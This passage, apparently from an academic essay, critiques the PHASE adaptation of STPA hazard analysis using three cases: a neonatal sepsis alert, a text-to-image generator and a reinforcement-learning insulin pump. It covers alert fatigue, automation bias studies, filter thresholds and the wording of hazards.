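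The nine unsafe actions in the data boundary are ordinary mistakes, such as applying the wrong inclusion criteria or labelling an infant with sepsis as a control. The diagram shows a hospital database manager and separate teams for data collection and data processing. In this project the same people made up both teams, but an analyst could easily assume from the diagram that one team checks the other. The diagram also leaves out the staff who enforce privacy rules, although a breach of those rules is the first hazard listed. One of the loss scenarios is poor anonymisation practice in the hospital, and nobody in the diagram has the authority to correct it.

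Within the model boundary, the data scientist controls model selection, tuning and the simulation of hospital stays. One group of loss scenarios concerns simulations that assume idealised data or clinicians. This concern applies to the 47 per cent result, because the replay can show when an alarm would have sounded, but not whether a physician would have believed it or been too busy with another infant to respond.

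The hazards for clinical use do not meet the criteria in the *STPA Handbook*, because they describe what one component, the physician, does or fails to understand. A misunderstood output is a cause of a hazard. The hazards themselves would be the system states that lead to a loss, "an infant with sepsis is not receiving treatment" and "an infant without sepsis is receiving antibiotics". Naming the physician in a hazard draws attention to the physician's mistakes, even when an infant goes untreated because the alert failed or the laboratory was slow.

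### When advice becomes a command

Rismani and colleagues drew the boundary of the clinical system in two ways, and the comparison is the most useful result of the case. Both versions include a physician, a medical laboratory, an infant and the early warning system.

If physicians may use the alert as they see fit, the physician is at the top of the control structure. One control action is to order a blood culture from the laboratory, and the other is to diagnose and treat the infant. The alert is feedback, so its arrow points up to the physician.

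If the hospital requires physicians to use the alert, the early warning system moves above the physician in the control diagram. Its alarm now constrains what the physician does, so the arrow between them points down and the diagram has three control actions. The system's weights, threshold and alarm sound do not change.

Moving the arrow changes which step of the analysis covers a missed alarm. When use is optional, a missed alarm is faulty feedback, which the analyst considers only in step four, as one possible reason the physician failed to order a test. When use is mandatory, it is an unsafe control action in step three, with its own constraint that the system must sound an alarm when an infant is developing sepsis. Someone other than the physician must then be responsible for that constraint.

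The twelve unsafe actions for clinical use cover three relationships, including the alarm from the system to the physician. The list therefore follows the mandatory diagram, although Rismani and colleagues say that a clinician always decides in this case. With the optional diagram, the unsafe actions under the alarm would become loss scenarios. A difference in the number of unsafe actions between two systems could therefore reflect different hospital policies.

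One could also dispute that the alert becomes a controller, because authority over the physician belongs to the hospital managers who made the rule, not to a weighted sum. A fuller diagram would put the managers at the top, with one arrow to the physician ("follow the alert") and another to the alert ("sound above this threshold"). Rismani and colleagues list hospital management among the stakeholders but leave it out of this diagram. They also omit the nurse and the parents, for simplicity. Including management lets the analyst ask what feedback managers get about false alarms and how quickly they can withdraw the rule.

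"Mandatory" can mean several things too. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), a review, sorts the ways hospitals deliver predictions into five patterns, each of which constrains something different.

| How staff receive the prediction | What it constrains |
|---|---|
| A score on a dashboard | Nothing; clinicians look when they want to |
| A list of patients at high risk | The order in which staff see patients, if they follow the list |
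| A pop-up that requires acknowledgement | The clinician's use of the screen until they respond |
| A link to a prepared set of orders | Which orders are easiest to place; the clinician still confirms them |
| A message to a response team | Where the team goes next |

Pop-ups were the most common form of alert in real deployments. A pop-up controls a physician's attention for a few seconds but does not constrain the treatment, so neither of the two sepsis diagrams describes it well. The analyst needs to draw an arrow for each thing the alert constrains.

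*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically activates a hospital's rapid response team. The automatic notifications were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more activations of the team. Other changes in the hospital could explain the association, but the result is a reason not to assume that taking a decision away from people makes care more dangerous. The software controls whether the team is called, while the team still decides on treatment. Interaction mode is therefore a property of each control action, and one system can combine several modes.

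### A thousand assessments

A small calculation shows why most alarms from even a good alert are false. Suppose the system makes 1,000 assessments, and sepsis is developing in 5 per cent of them. The system sounds the alarm in 80 per cent of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented, and are more favourable than the Dutch model's results suggest.

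| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (about 30 per cent) are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because assessments without sepsis are 19 times as common as assessments with it.

The proportion would be worse on a real ward, because if the system checks every infant each hour, sepsis is present in far fewer than 5 per cent of assessments. With the same specificity, a healthy infant would set off an average of 2.4 false alarms a day, and a ward of 20 healthy infants would have 48. To keep that to three a day, the ward would need a specificity of about 99.4 per cent. The hospital can achieve this by raising the alert threshold, but the system will then miss more sepsis. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of alarms, and van den Berg and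 colleagues report both.

The software applied its threshold correctly in all 95 false alarms, so none of them is a malfunction. Their consequences depend on the interaction mode. If physicians must follow every alarm, they order 95 unnecessary blood tests. If they may ignore alarms, they learn that most are false and begin to respond late or not at all. Rismani and colleagues include the second problem among their unsafe control actions, as a system that issues too many alerts. With all five parts, it could read: the early warning system (source) provides (type) an alarm (control action) when the infant does not have sepsis and staff have already answered many false alarms that day (context), which leads to an infant with sepsis going untreated (link to hazard).

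A false alarm at one infant's bed causes harm later, when a physician ignores a true alarm at another infant's bed. An analyst who judged each alarm only by its effect on the patient being monitored would miss this hazard, so the context has to include earlier alarms.

Hospitals in the United States have seen the effect with the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into a widely used electronic health record system. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of its alerts in 2023. If staff in the example responded to a random 13 per cent of alarms, they would act on about 5 of the 40 true ones, and the effective sensitivity would fall from 80 per cent to about 10 per cent. The article attributes the low figure to workload and alert fatigue as much as to the model.

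The model also had label leakage. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 per cent of cases, but in only 63 per cent when the evaluation used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53 per cent when it used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent performance came from the clinicians' own suspicion. This is the hazard that Rismani and colleagues placed in the data boundary, and in the clinic it produced alerts for patients whose physicians already suspected sepsis.

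Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by letting staff mute an alert for a while, but muting is a new control action that can itself be unsafe. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the second version of the Epic model in one regional health system. When the researchers modelled muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off early false alarms, and muting those also silences the later, correct ones. The health system had not recalibrated the model to its own patients, which would probably have helped. Even so, an analyst who adds a mute button as a safety requirement has to return to step three of STPA and identify when muting is unsafe.

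The evidence on how many alerts are too many is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses assessed themselves, and only once, so the study cannot show that the alerts caused these differences.

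Some sepsis alerts do work. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department. With the alert, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60 per cent with standard care. TREWS, an American system designed with nurses and intensive care doctors, was associated with lower mortality from sepsis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026), another review, suggests that the benefit of TREWS may depend heavily on how promptly a clinician confirms the alert and acts on it. This fits the STAMP view that safety is a property of the whole system, which here includes the alert, its recipient and the treatment that follows.

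### Does the person who decides have control?

A person can make the final decision and still be unable to prevent an accident. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, investigated the accidents with Clark Turner. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator made a typing mistake and corrected it quickly. A software error then left the machine wrongly set, and it gave the patient an overdose. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose that was much too low. Such messages appeared often and rarely meant danger, and the operator could resume treatment with a single key. The operator also couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.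 The operator pressed the key, and the machine gave the patient a second overdose.

The operator was in the loop by this section's definition, because the second dose needed a keypress. But the feedback was false, the message contained no explanation, and the operator had learned from many harmless stops to carry on. The manufacturer had also removed the hardware interlocks that protected patients on earlier models. An analyst who treated the operator as the safeguard would have relied on someone who had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

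With modern AI, the feedback can be persuasive as well as wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

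Physicians can be misled by AI advice even when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points on each. Only about 70 per cent consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

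The optional diagram would show all of these physicians at the top, with the AI as a source of feedback. That would be correct, since none of them had to follow the AI's advice, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the physicians would catch the errors.

However, advice can help more than it harms. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 736 decisions, physicians changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They also judged whether the citations supported the AI's answer. When a physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed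 to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. Still, the finding complicates efforts to make AI safer by having it show its evidence, because that evidence can also persuade physicians of wrong answers.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' assessments of tissue samples, harmful changes instead outnumbered helpful ones. Out of 560 assessments with AI support, experts changed 29 from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. The harmful changes make up about 7 per cent of all assessments, compared with 3 per cent in the dermatology study. The dermatology study's figures for wrong advice are higher because they cover only decisions where the AI was wrong. An analyst who needs a number for a new system should look for this kind of figure, because the rate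 among all decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

None of these experiments measured what happens on a ward. The participants worked on prepared cases, the researchers sometimes planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, and much of the advice came as fluent text. People may find an alarm based on heart rate less persuasive without such text, and no trial has tested the Dutch alert on physicians. The experiments do show that a person's decision is not an independent check on the AI when their understanding of the situation comes partly from it.

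Thomas's four conditions for a controller are a practical test of whether a human is in control. A physician on the neonatal ward has a goal and can act by ordering a blood culture, but may not meet the other two conditions. The physician needs to observe the infant by some route other than the alert, and needs a model of the alert that includes when it tends to be wrong. A physician who has 20 infants to look after and knows only that "the system checks for sepsis" does not meet them. The 10 missed cases in the example then become more dangerous, because the physician is less likely to suspect sepsis when there is no alert.

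### Extending the analysis to people and teams

Standard STPA may explain a physician ignoring a true alarm with little more than "the physician's mental model was wrong". Several researchers, most of them at MIT, have added detail to this part of the analysis.

In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Montes (2016) argues that STPA needs more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and proposes an extension called STPA-RC. STPA-RC follows the controller's work from the availability of information through detection, the process model and the control algorithm to the generation of an action. It also covers outside factors, such as how well the equipment suits its users and the pressures an organisation puts on them.

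The extension separates possible causes of the ignored alarm that need different remedies. The physician may have been out of the room when the alarm sounded, or may have been there and not picked it out among the other alarms. They may have heard it and believed it was false, or believed it and followed a ward habit of waiting for a second sign. They may have ordered the test on a form that never reached the laboratory. Better training would help with one or two of these at most.

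Megan France's thesis *Engineering for Humans* (2017), also from MIT, examines the mental model more closely. It separates beliefs about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment, and examines how a person forms and updates each one. For AI, the beliefs about behaviour matter most. A physician may correctly believe that the alert is silent but wrongly believe that it takes laboratory results into account. Its features come from heart rate and oxygen saturation, so its silence is not evidence that those results are normal.

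This suggests a safety requirement that the display indicate how reliable the output is in each case. Qazi and colleagues tested something similar in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). One group of physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cue improved the physicians' model of the AI. But the traffic light is another component that can be wrong, and language models may share the same mistakes, so the loss scenarios should include a green light on a wrong answer.

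Control and feedback also poorly describe how colleagues work something out together. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that PHASE has trouble capturing joint decisions and social influence. Andrew Kopeikin's STPA-Teaming, another extension from MIT, covers controllers that share a task and identifies combinations of control actions that are unsafe together. On the sepsis ward, a nurse may mute the alert because a physician is about to examine the infant, while the physician puts off the examination because the alert is running. Either action would be acceptable on its own, and a table with one row per controller would not show the unsafe combination.

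The person in such a team also influences the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently. Some clinicians saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own opinion first. When the clinician went first, the AI's second opinion partly repeated the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

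An analyst might respond by requiring the clinician and the AI to each give an opinion before seeing the other's. Either order has drawbacks, however. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for those who saw it second and 75 per cent for those with conventional resources. On final diagnoses and next steps, the first group scored about 9 per cent higher than the second. But GPT-4 averaged 87 per cent on these cases on its own, so following it usually helped. When a model gives no early warning in half of the cases, as the sepsis alert may, the clinician's independent judgement matters more, and the requirement to record it first is easier to justify.

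## Choosing losses and system boundaries for a general-purpose image generator

The first step of STPA is fairly easy when a device has one job. Rismani and colleagues describe the insulin device's job as delivering the right dose at the right time to every patient. Its two hazards, giving a patient more insulin than needed or less, follow almost directly from that job, and nobody wants either one for any patient.

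People can use the same image generator to plan a film, illustrate a lesson or fake a photograph of a neighbour. A picture of a bombed street may be useful for a war film but does harm if someone posts it as news. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be something people want to prevent, and there are few pictures that people would want to prevent in every use. Before writing down any hazards, the analyst therefore has to decide whose losses count and which use to analyse.

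### What artists and developers did not want to lose

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues first published the text-to-image case in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). They interviewed eight people from industry for an hour each. Some developed and evaluated image models, some built parts of a public demonstration platform (a "demo"), and some managed a demo's release. The researchers also held a workshop in three 90-minute parts with 15 professional artists from six countries. The artists first described how they used image generators. A researcher then presented a taxonomy of sociotechnical harms, and the artists discussed which of them they saw in these tools. The last part covered ways to reduce the harms.

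Leveson and Thomas suggest finding losses by listing the stakeholders, asking what each values, and turning each value into a loss. The artists valued creativity, a diverse audience, access to artistic tools, efficiency, and their own reputation and identity. The developers wanted efficient systems that produce good and appropriate images for diverse users, and wanted to protect their company's reputation. The researchers derived six losses from these values: loss of creativity, diversity in the images, accessibility (who can use the tool), efficiency, quality, and reputation.

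In the PHASE study, Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when the AI falls short of expectations, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to people and groups that fit neither category, such as loss of privacy.

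| Kind of loss | Sepsis alert | Insulin dosing | Text-to-image tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury of an infant | Death or injury of the patient | None |
| Performance-related | Time; the physician's credibility | Efficiency; money | Efficiency; quality; reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life, including comfort and autonomy | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

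Only the image generator has no safety-critical loss, and half of its losses are sociotechnical. This difference between the cases seems real, but the boundaries between the three kinds of loss are unclear. In the PHASE guideline's worked example on COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, the judge's loss of credibility is an interpersonal harm, which counts as a sociotechnical loss. In the sepsis case, the physician's loss of credibility is performance-related. An analyst can still use the three kinds as a checklist, but it would be unwise to compare two systems by counting their losses of each kind.

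A more serious problem is that the six losses reflect the interests of the people whom the researchers consulted. The 2023 paper mentions non-consensual sexual imagery as a known danger of image generators, one that can harm the victim's mental health and reputation, but none of the six losses covers harm to the person pictured. Such an image falls under the hazard "system generates an unsafe image", which the paper links to diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation. Participants had asked to protect the reputations of artists and companies. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the results of an analysis by the losses those results lead to, so stakeholders using this list would rank a fake nude of a real woman by concerns such as image quality and company reputation, without counting the harm to her.

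An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute starts with the victims instead, arguing that these images harm the women they depict and also harm women as a group by restricting their autonomy. An analyst who agreed would add a seventh loss, perhaps "a person loses control over intimate images of themselves". The six existing losses also omit privacy and intellectual property, although the interviews identified lawyers who advise on both. They omit artists' income too, although the 2023 paper notes that artists worry about their livelihoods and about developers training models on their work.

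### From "use of the demo" to one storyboard

Rismani and colleagues considered the boundary "use of the demo" too vague, because an analyst could not tell whether a hazard was controllable within it. Suppose the hazard is that false or harmful content reaches the public. The company behind the demo can filter prompts and images, but it does not know whether a user wants a picture of a flooded town for a film or for a hoax. The users could be anyone and could publish the picture anywhere, so the analyst has no particular person to assign a constraint to.

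They therefore drew the boundary around a filmmaker who uses the demo to make a storyboard for a client's video. The hazard can now be controlled through the prompts the filmmaker enters, the filters that screen them, and the decision to publish. A safety requirement could be that the filmmaker must label any generated scene that viewers might mistake for a real event. This requirement would make little sense if the boundary were drawn around "use of the demo", since a teacher who shows a class a generated dinosaur has no reason to follow it.

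The guideline gives three considerations for choosing a boundary: what the system's designers can control, how much information the analyst has, and what the analysis is for. Because they lacked information, the researchers left out boundaries they considered worthwhile, such as the design and evaluation of the model.

A narrow boundary can leave out misuse. The filmmaker in this diagram is honest and works for a client, so nobody in it is trying to make a fake nude or a hoax. Each further use needs its own boundary, and the possible uses are unlimited. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends that deployers, the organisations that put an AI system to work, assess the harms of their specific use rather than the full range of possible risks. A film studio can do this, but the company that runs a public demo has not chosen one use and needs some way to decide which ones to analyse.

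The company could choose a system boundary by starting from a loss. For the seventh loss above, the boundary would be "making and distributing an intimate image of a real person". The essay describes who could intervene at each stage. Suppliers of training data can screen it against databases such as StopNCII, whose staff work with victims. Model developers can test and filter what their models produce. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, requires websites to set up a process for removing such images when a victim notifies them. The company controls only some of these stages, so its analysis would have to treat the websites as part of the environment. A regulator could draw the boundary around the suppliers, developers and websites together.

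For the insulin device, the choice of user matters much less. Patients differ in how much insulin they need, but an overdose is a hazard for all of them, and a new patient does not require a new system boundary.

### What the three analyses found

| Boundary | Hazards, shortened | Control actions examined | UCAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing training data | The data are of low quality, contain harmful content, or lack diverse representation | 4 | 22 |
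| Integrating the model with its filters | The image does not match the prompt; the system produces no image; it produces an unsafe one | 6 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard and video | The artist cannot make a video; the video does not meet the client's requirements; it spreads false and harmful information | 3 | 9 |

Data processing has 5.5 unsafe control actions for each control action examined, compared with about 3 for the other two boundaries. The researchers found these unsafe control actions by brainstorming, so the higher figure does not show that data processing is the most dangerous stage. A longer session on the storyboard might have closed the gap.

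The data boundary begins when a team has selected its source datasets and ends when a training set is ready. Obtaining the images falls outside this boundary, so an analyst who added artists' consent to the losses would still have found no control action to examine inside it. Within the boundary, a responsible-ML team sets requirements for the data, and a product team designs the filters that apply them. Parti's data card lists six such filters, which remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult images, text associated with adult content, captions that match their images poorly, and captions that are mostly numbers.

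In one of the 22 unsafe control actions, the responsible-ML team sends its filtering requirements too late, which can lead to all three hazards. In another, the language filter removes English words that are too new for it to recognise. The researchers believe nobody had described this problem before. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the filtered data may not understand prompts from artists in those groups.

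In most of the loss scenarios for this boundary, the product team and the responsible-ML team do not talk enough. In one, the product team does not explain what the tool is for, so the responsible-ML team falls back on generic guidelines. In another, the responsible-ML team has a backlog of reviews, and the product team goes ahead with old filters. In a third, the company has no policy for choosing requirements, and staff improvise them.

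For the integration boundary, the researchers assumed a simple product with a classifier that screens prompts, the image model, and a classifier that screens finished images. In some loss scenarios, the product team reuses a filter threshold that suited an earlier product because it lacks the time or knowledge to change it, or because nobody is clearly responsible for it. In another, the team worries about lawsuits and restricts the colours or shapes that the model may use, which limits artists' creativity. The team also receives no feedback from the image classifier, so it keeps adjusting the model without seeing what the classifier blocks.

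In the storyboard boundary, the client gives requirements to the filmmaker, the filmmaker enters prompts into the demo, and the viewer receives a message through the video. The client may state the requirements vaguely or late. A filter may block the filmmaker's prompt, or the demo may produce worse pictures because its training data contained little from the filmmaker's culture. Viewers may mistake a generated scene for a real one.

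The diagram shows the finished video as an automated controller. This is a mistake by the *Handbook*'s test, because a video makes no decisions and has no authority over anyone. A better control action would be "Publish the video", issued by the filmmaker. This would also add the decision to publish to the diagram, so the analyst could ask when publishing is unsafe.

All of these scenarios are plausible, but none describes an incident at a particular company. The researchers assumed how the two teams divide their work and called the result a proof of concept. The links between hazards and losses are also unstable. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues linked harmful content in the training data to accessibility, quality and reputation. The supplement to the PHASE study replaces quality with diversity and gives no reason. Losses as broad as "diversity" and "quality" allow either reading. In the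 insulin case, the links are stable, but the supplement links both dosing hazards to all four losses, which doesn't help anyone decide which hazard to deal with first.

### One threshold and two losses

A safety filter typically scores each prompt and, like the sepsis alert, acts when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful prompts but also blocks more legitimate ones.

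Suppose users enter 1,000 prompts, of which 980 are legitimate and 20 ask for harmful images, and every harmful prompt that passes the filter produces a harmful image. The table below uses invented figures to show how three filter thresholds might perform. Its last three columns give the total loss, measured in blocked legitimate prompts, if one harmful image is as bad as 5, 20 or 100 blocked legitimate prompts.

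| Threshold | Legitimate prompts blocked | Harmful images produced | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 | Cost at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (lenient) | 5 | 12 | 65 | 245 | 1,205 |
| 0.6 | 49 | 5 | 74 | 149 | 549 |
| 0.3 (strict) | 196 | 1 | 201 | 216 | 296 |

The lenient threshold has the lowest weighted loss at a weight of 5, the middle one at 20 and the strict one at 100. STPA lets stakeholders rank losses but does not supply the weight. A ranking alone gives an absurd answer, because if preventing harmful images always comes before creativity, the best filter blocks every prompt.

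Conflicts like this predate AI. The *Handbook*'s example hazards for a nuclear plant include both a release of radioactive material and a reactor shutdown, which stops the plant from generating power. These hazards conflict when the reactor overheats, because shutting it down may then be the right response. The context in an unsafe control action resolves the conflict by distinguishing the two situations: operators must shut down the reactor when it is too hot, but must not when it is running normally.

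A filter threshold of 0.3 is unsafe when artists are writing legitimate prompts about violence or sex, and a threshold of 0.9 is unsafe when users are asking for sexual images of real people. Both contexts exist at the same time on a public demo, so the team that sets its single threshold cannot use context to choose a safe value.

The analysis can still help if stakeholders state limits instead of a ranking. Suppose they accept, per 1,000 prompts, at most one harmful image and at most 98 blocked legitimate prompts (a tenth of the legitimate ones). None of the three thresholds meets both limits. The team could then keep the prompt filter at 0.6 and add an image filter that catches four of the five remaining harmful images and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. Together, the filters would let through one harmful image and block 68 legitimate requests (49 prompts and about 19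 images), which meets both limits. This calculation assumes that the image filter catches most of what the prompt filter missed, and the second filter would add little if both tend to miss the same content.

An overall rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 980 legitimate prompts come from artists in one community, whose vocabulary the filter associates with harmful content. If 30 of the 49 blocked legitimate prompts are theirs, the filter blocks 30 per cent of their prompts and about 2 per cent of everyone else's, while the overall rate is still 5 per cent. A team that tracked only the overall rate would notice some loss of creativity but miss the loss of accessibility, so a safety requirement should cover the rate in each group.

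Someone also has to be in charge of the threshold. In the PHASE supplement, one unsafe control action is the product team failing to set suitable thresholds, but the loss scenarios attribute the problem to the responsible-ML team not updating them. The supplement lists unclear ownership of filter settings as a cause of such failures.

### Is a longer list of losses an adaptation?

Rismani and colleagues write that applying the first step to AI "required a substantive reinterpretation", because the traditional notion of loss was too narrow. The *Handbook* gives little support for this, since its definition already lets stakeholders choose what counts as a loss. It also has analysts decide at the outset whether to cover privacy, security or performance, and one of its chapters applies STPA to how well a company does its engineering. The 2023 paper also counts against the claim, because it found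 social and ethical hazards with the unaltered method and presented this as a strength.

The PHASE supplement acknowledges that the *Handbook* recognises wider uses of STPA, but says existing applications mostly concern safety-critical systems. In the main text, Rismani and colleagues count the expanded set of losses among their contributions. They add that no guideline can force an analyst to be thorough, but that listing losses first lets others challenge any omission. That benefit comes from STPA, since the *Handbook* already puts losses first. PHASE adds advice on where to look for losses: five categories of sociotechnical harm, existing regulations, and research with affected communities.

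Such advice could be valuable. For the image generator, the interpersonal harm category, one of the five, would cover the person shown in a fake nude, and a review of regulations would have turned up privacy. But the researchers had already shown the artists a taxonomy of harms in 2023, and they kept the same six losses when they later included the case in PHASE. A checklist evidently does not help much if the losses still come only from the participants' values. The analyst also has to find someone who can speak for people who are not taking part. The broader advice is therefore useful guidance for carrying out step one, but it does not change the step itself.

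### Hazards that are really causes

The sepsis hazard "the physician misunderstands the output" describes a cause, as the previous section explained. Leveson and Thomas reject a very similar example, "operator is distracted", for the same reason. The problem appears elsewhere in PHASE, which also departs from their criteria in some other ways.

| Hazard in PHASE | Difficulty | A possible rewording |
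|---|---|---|
| The judge misuses the system (COMPAS) | It names one person's action and does not specify the misuse | A court is detaining a defendant because of a score computed from wrong data |
| The artist cannot create a video | It names one person within the system | The client has no video on the delivery date |
| The system generates an unsafe image | "Unsafe" does not specify the condition | The demo is displaying a sexual image of a recognisable real person |
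| The system is unable to create a training dataset that does not contain harmful content | It describes an inability, and the team may be able to remove the content but not do it | The training dataset contains sexual images of people who did not consent |

The third hazard is better in its full wording, which adds "with adult content", though that would also cover a legitimate nude study. The fourth hazard was clearer in its 2023 wording, which was simply that the dataset contains harmful content.

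Other hazards in the study are well formed. "Artificial pancreas provides a larger dose than needed" is close to the wrong dose that the *Handbook* lists as a hazard of radiation therapy. In the three cases, the hazards that mention a person all come from the boundary in which people use the system: the physician with the sepsis alert, the physician who prescribes the artificial pancreas, and the artist. When a person makes the decisions, analysts are apparently tempted to record that person's mistake as the hazard.

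Rismani and colleagues defend a hazard of this type, "clinician misdiagnoses the patient", as system-level. They argue that an audit of the alert alone could find its accuracy acceptable, while the harm arises from an imperfect alert together with a clinician who trusts it too much. They are right that the explanation involves the whole system, but the hazard still names one component. They might also reply that they define hazards separately for each boundary, so a dataset can count as the system when the boundary is data processing. That works for a dataset, which is what the process produces, but not for a physician who shares the boundary with a laboratory, an infant and an alert.

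The wording also makes the analysis circular. In the COMPAS example, one hazard is that the judge misunderstands the prediction, and one of the loss scenarios is that the judge has an incorrect mental model of the software, so the cause is nearly the same as the hazard it is supposed to explain. If the hazard is instead that a court is detaining someone because of a wrong score, the judge's misunderstanding becomes one of several possible causes, along with a clerk's typing error and a form with no field for the relevant facts. The analyst can still examine the judge's understanding in step four of STPA, which already covers what each controller believes and why.

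## Unsafe control actions when a learned policy acts without a person

Of the three cases, the insulin device has the best-formed hazards and is the only one in which software acts on a person's body with nobody checking the action. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages tissue over the years, while too much can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death within hours. Many patients measure their glucose and inject insulin themselves. Others wear an artificial pancreas, which consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and software that sets the dose.

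Researchers usually establish doses in clinical trials, which often exclude people with other illnesses and underrepresent minorities. The standard dose therefore suits people who resemble the participants. Rismani and colleagues give this as the reason for using reinforcement learning, since an agent could adjust the dose to each patient's glucose response.

### The device, its design and the patient's care

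| Boundary | Hazards | Who or what acts | Some unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device in operation | The patient receives a larger or smaller dose than needed at a given time | The agent, the pump and the glucose sensor | The agent sets too large a dose; the pump delivers it at the wrong time |
| Designing the agent | In simulation, the agent gives a larger or smaller dose than needed | The developer, advised by a doctor | The developer specifies a poor reward, leaves out an important input or evaluates the agent too early |
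| Patient care | The physician misdiagnoses the patient's condition or cannot monitor it | The physician, the caregiver and the device | The physician prescribes the device for an unsuitable patient; the caregiver fails to intervene |

For the device in operation, Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and seven loss scenarios that apply to many of them:

- Developers design or train the algorithm badly.
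- They design the reward function badly.
- A faulty sensor gives the agent wrong observations.
- The sensor is physically broken.
- The sensor takes readings more or less often than expected.
- The pump, a valve or a tube is damaged.
- The pump's controller is out of tune with the agent's commands.

None of the 17 UCAs related directly to a social or ethical risk, but this result depends on where the analysts drew the boundary. Within the design boundary, one loss scenario is a training environment that leaves out underrepresented groups, which leads the device to give a wrong dose. Suppose the agent sets 4 units for a patient who needs 2, because no simulated patient it trained on responded so strongly to insulin. The device analysis would record a functional error, although the cause is the same exclusion that the project set out to correct.

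The device analysis also barely addresses autonomy, which the researchers include under loss of quality of life. The patient appears in the control diagram as a human controller but has no control action. An analyst who added "suspend delivery" as a control action for the patient could ask when the patient needs that option and whether the manufacturer has provided it.

### One dose and four ways to make it unsafe

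Clinicians in the United States measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). The usual target range is 70 to 180, and a level below 54 is severely low. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL over several hours, and the agent aims for 120. At a steady 200 mg/dL, the patient needs 2 units. The table applies STPA's four types of UCA to the agent's command "set insulin dose". H-1 is a larger dose than the patient needs at that time, and H-2 is a smaller one.

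| Type | The agent's unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | It sets no dose when glucose is 250 mg/dL and rising and no earlier insulin is active | Glucose stays far above 180 [H-2] |
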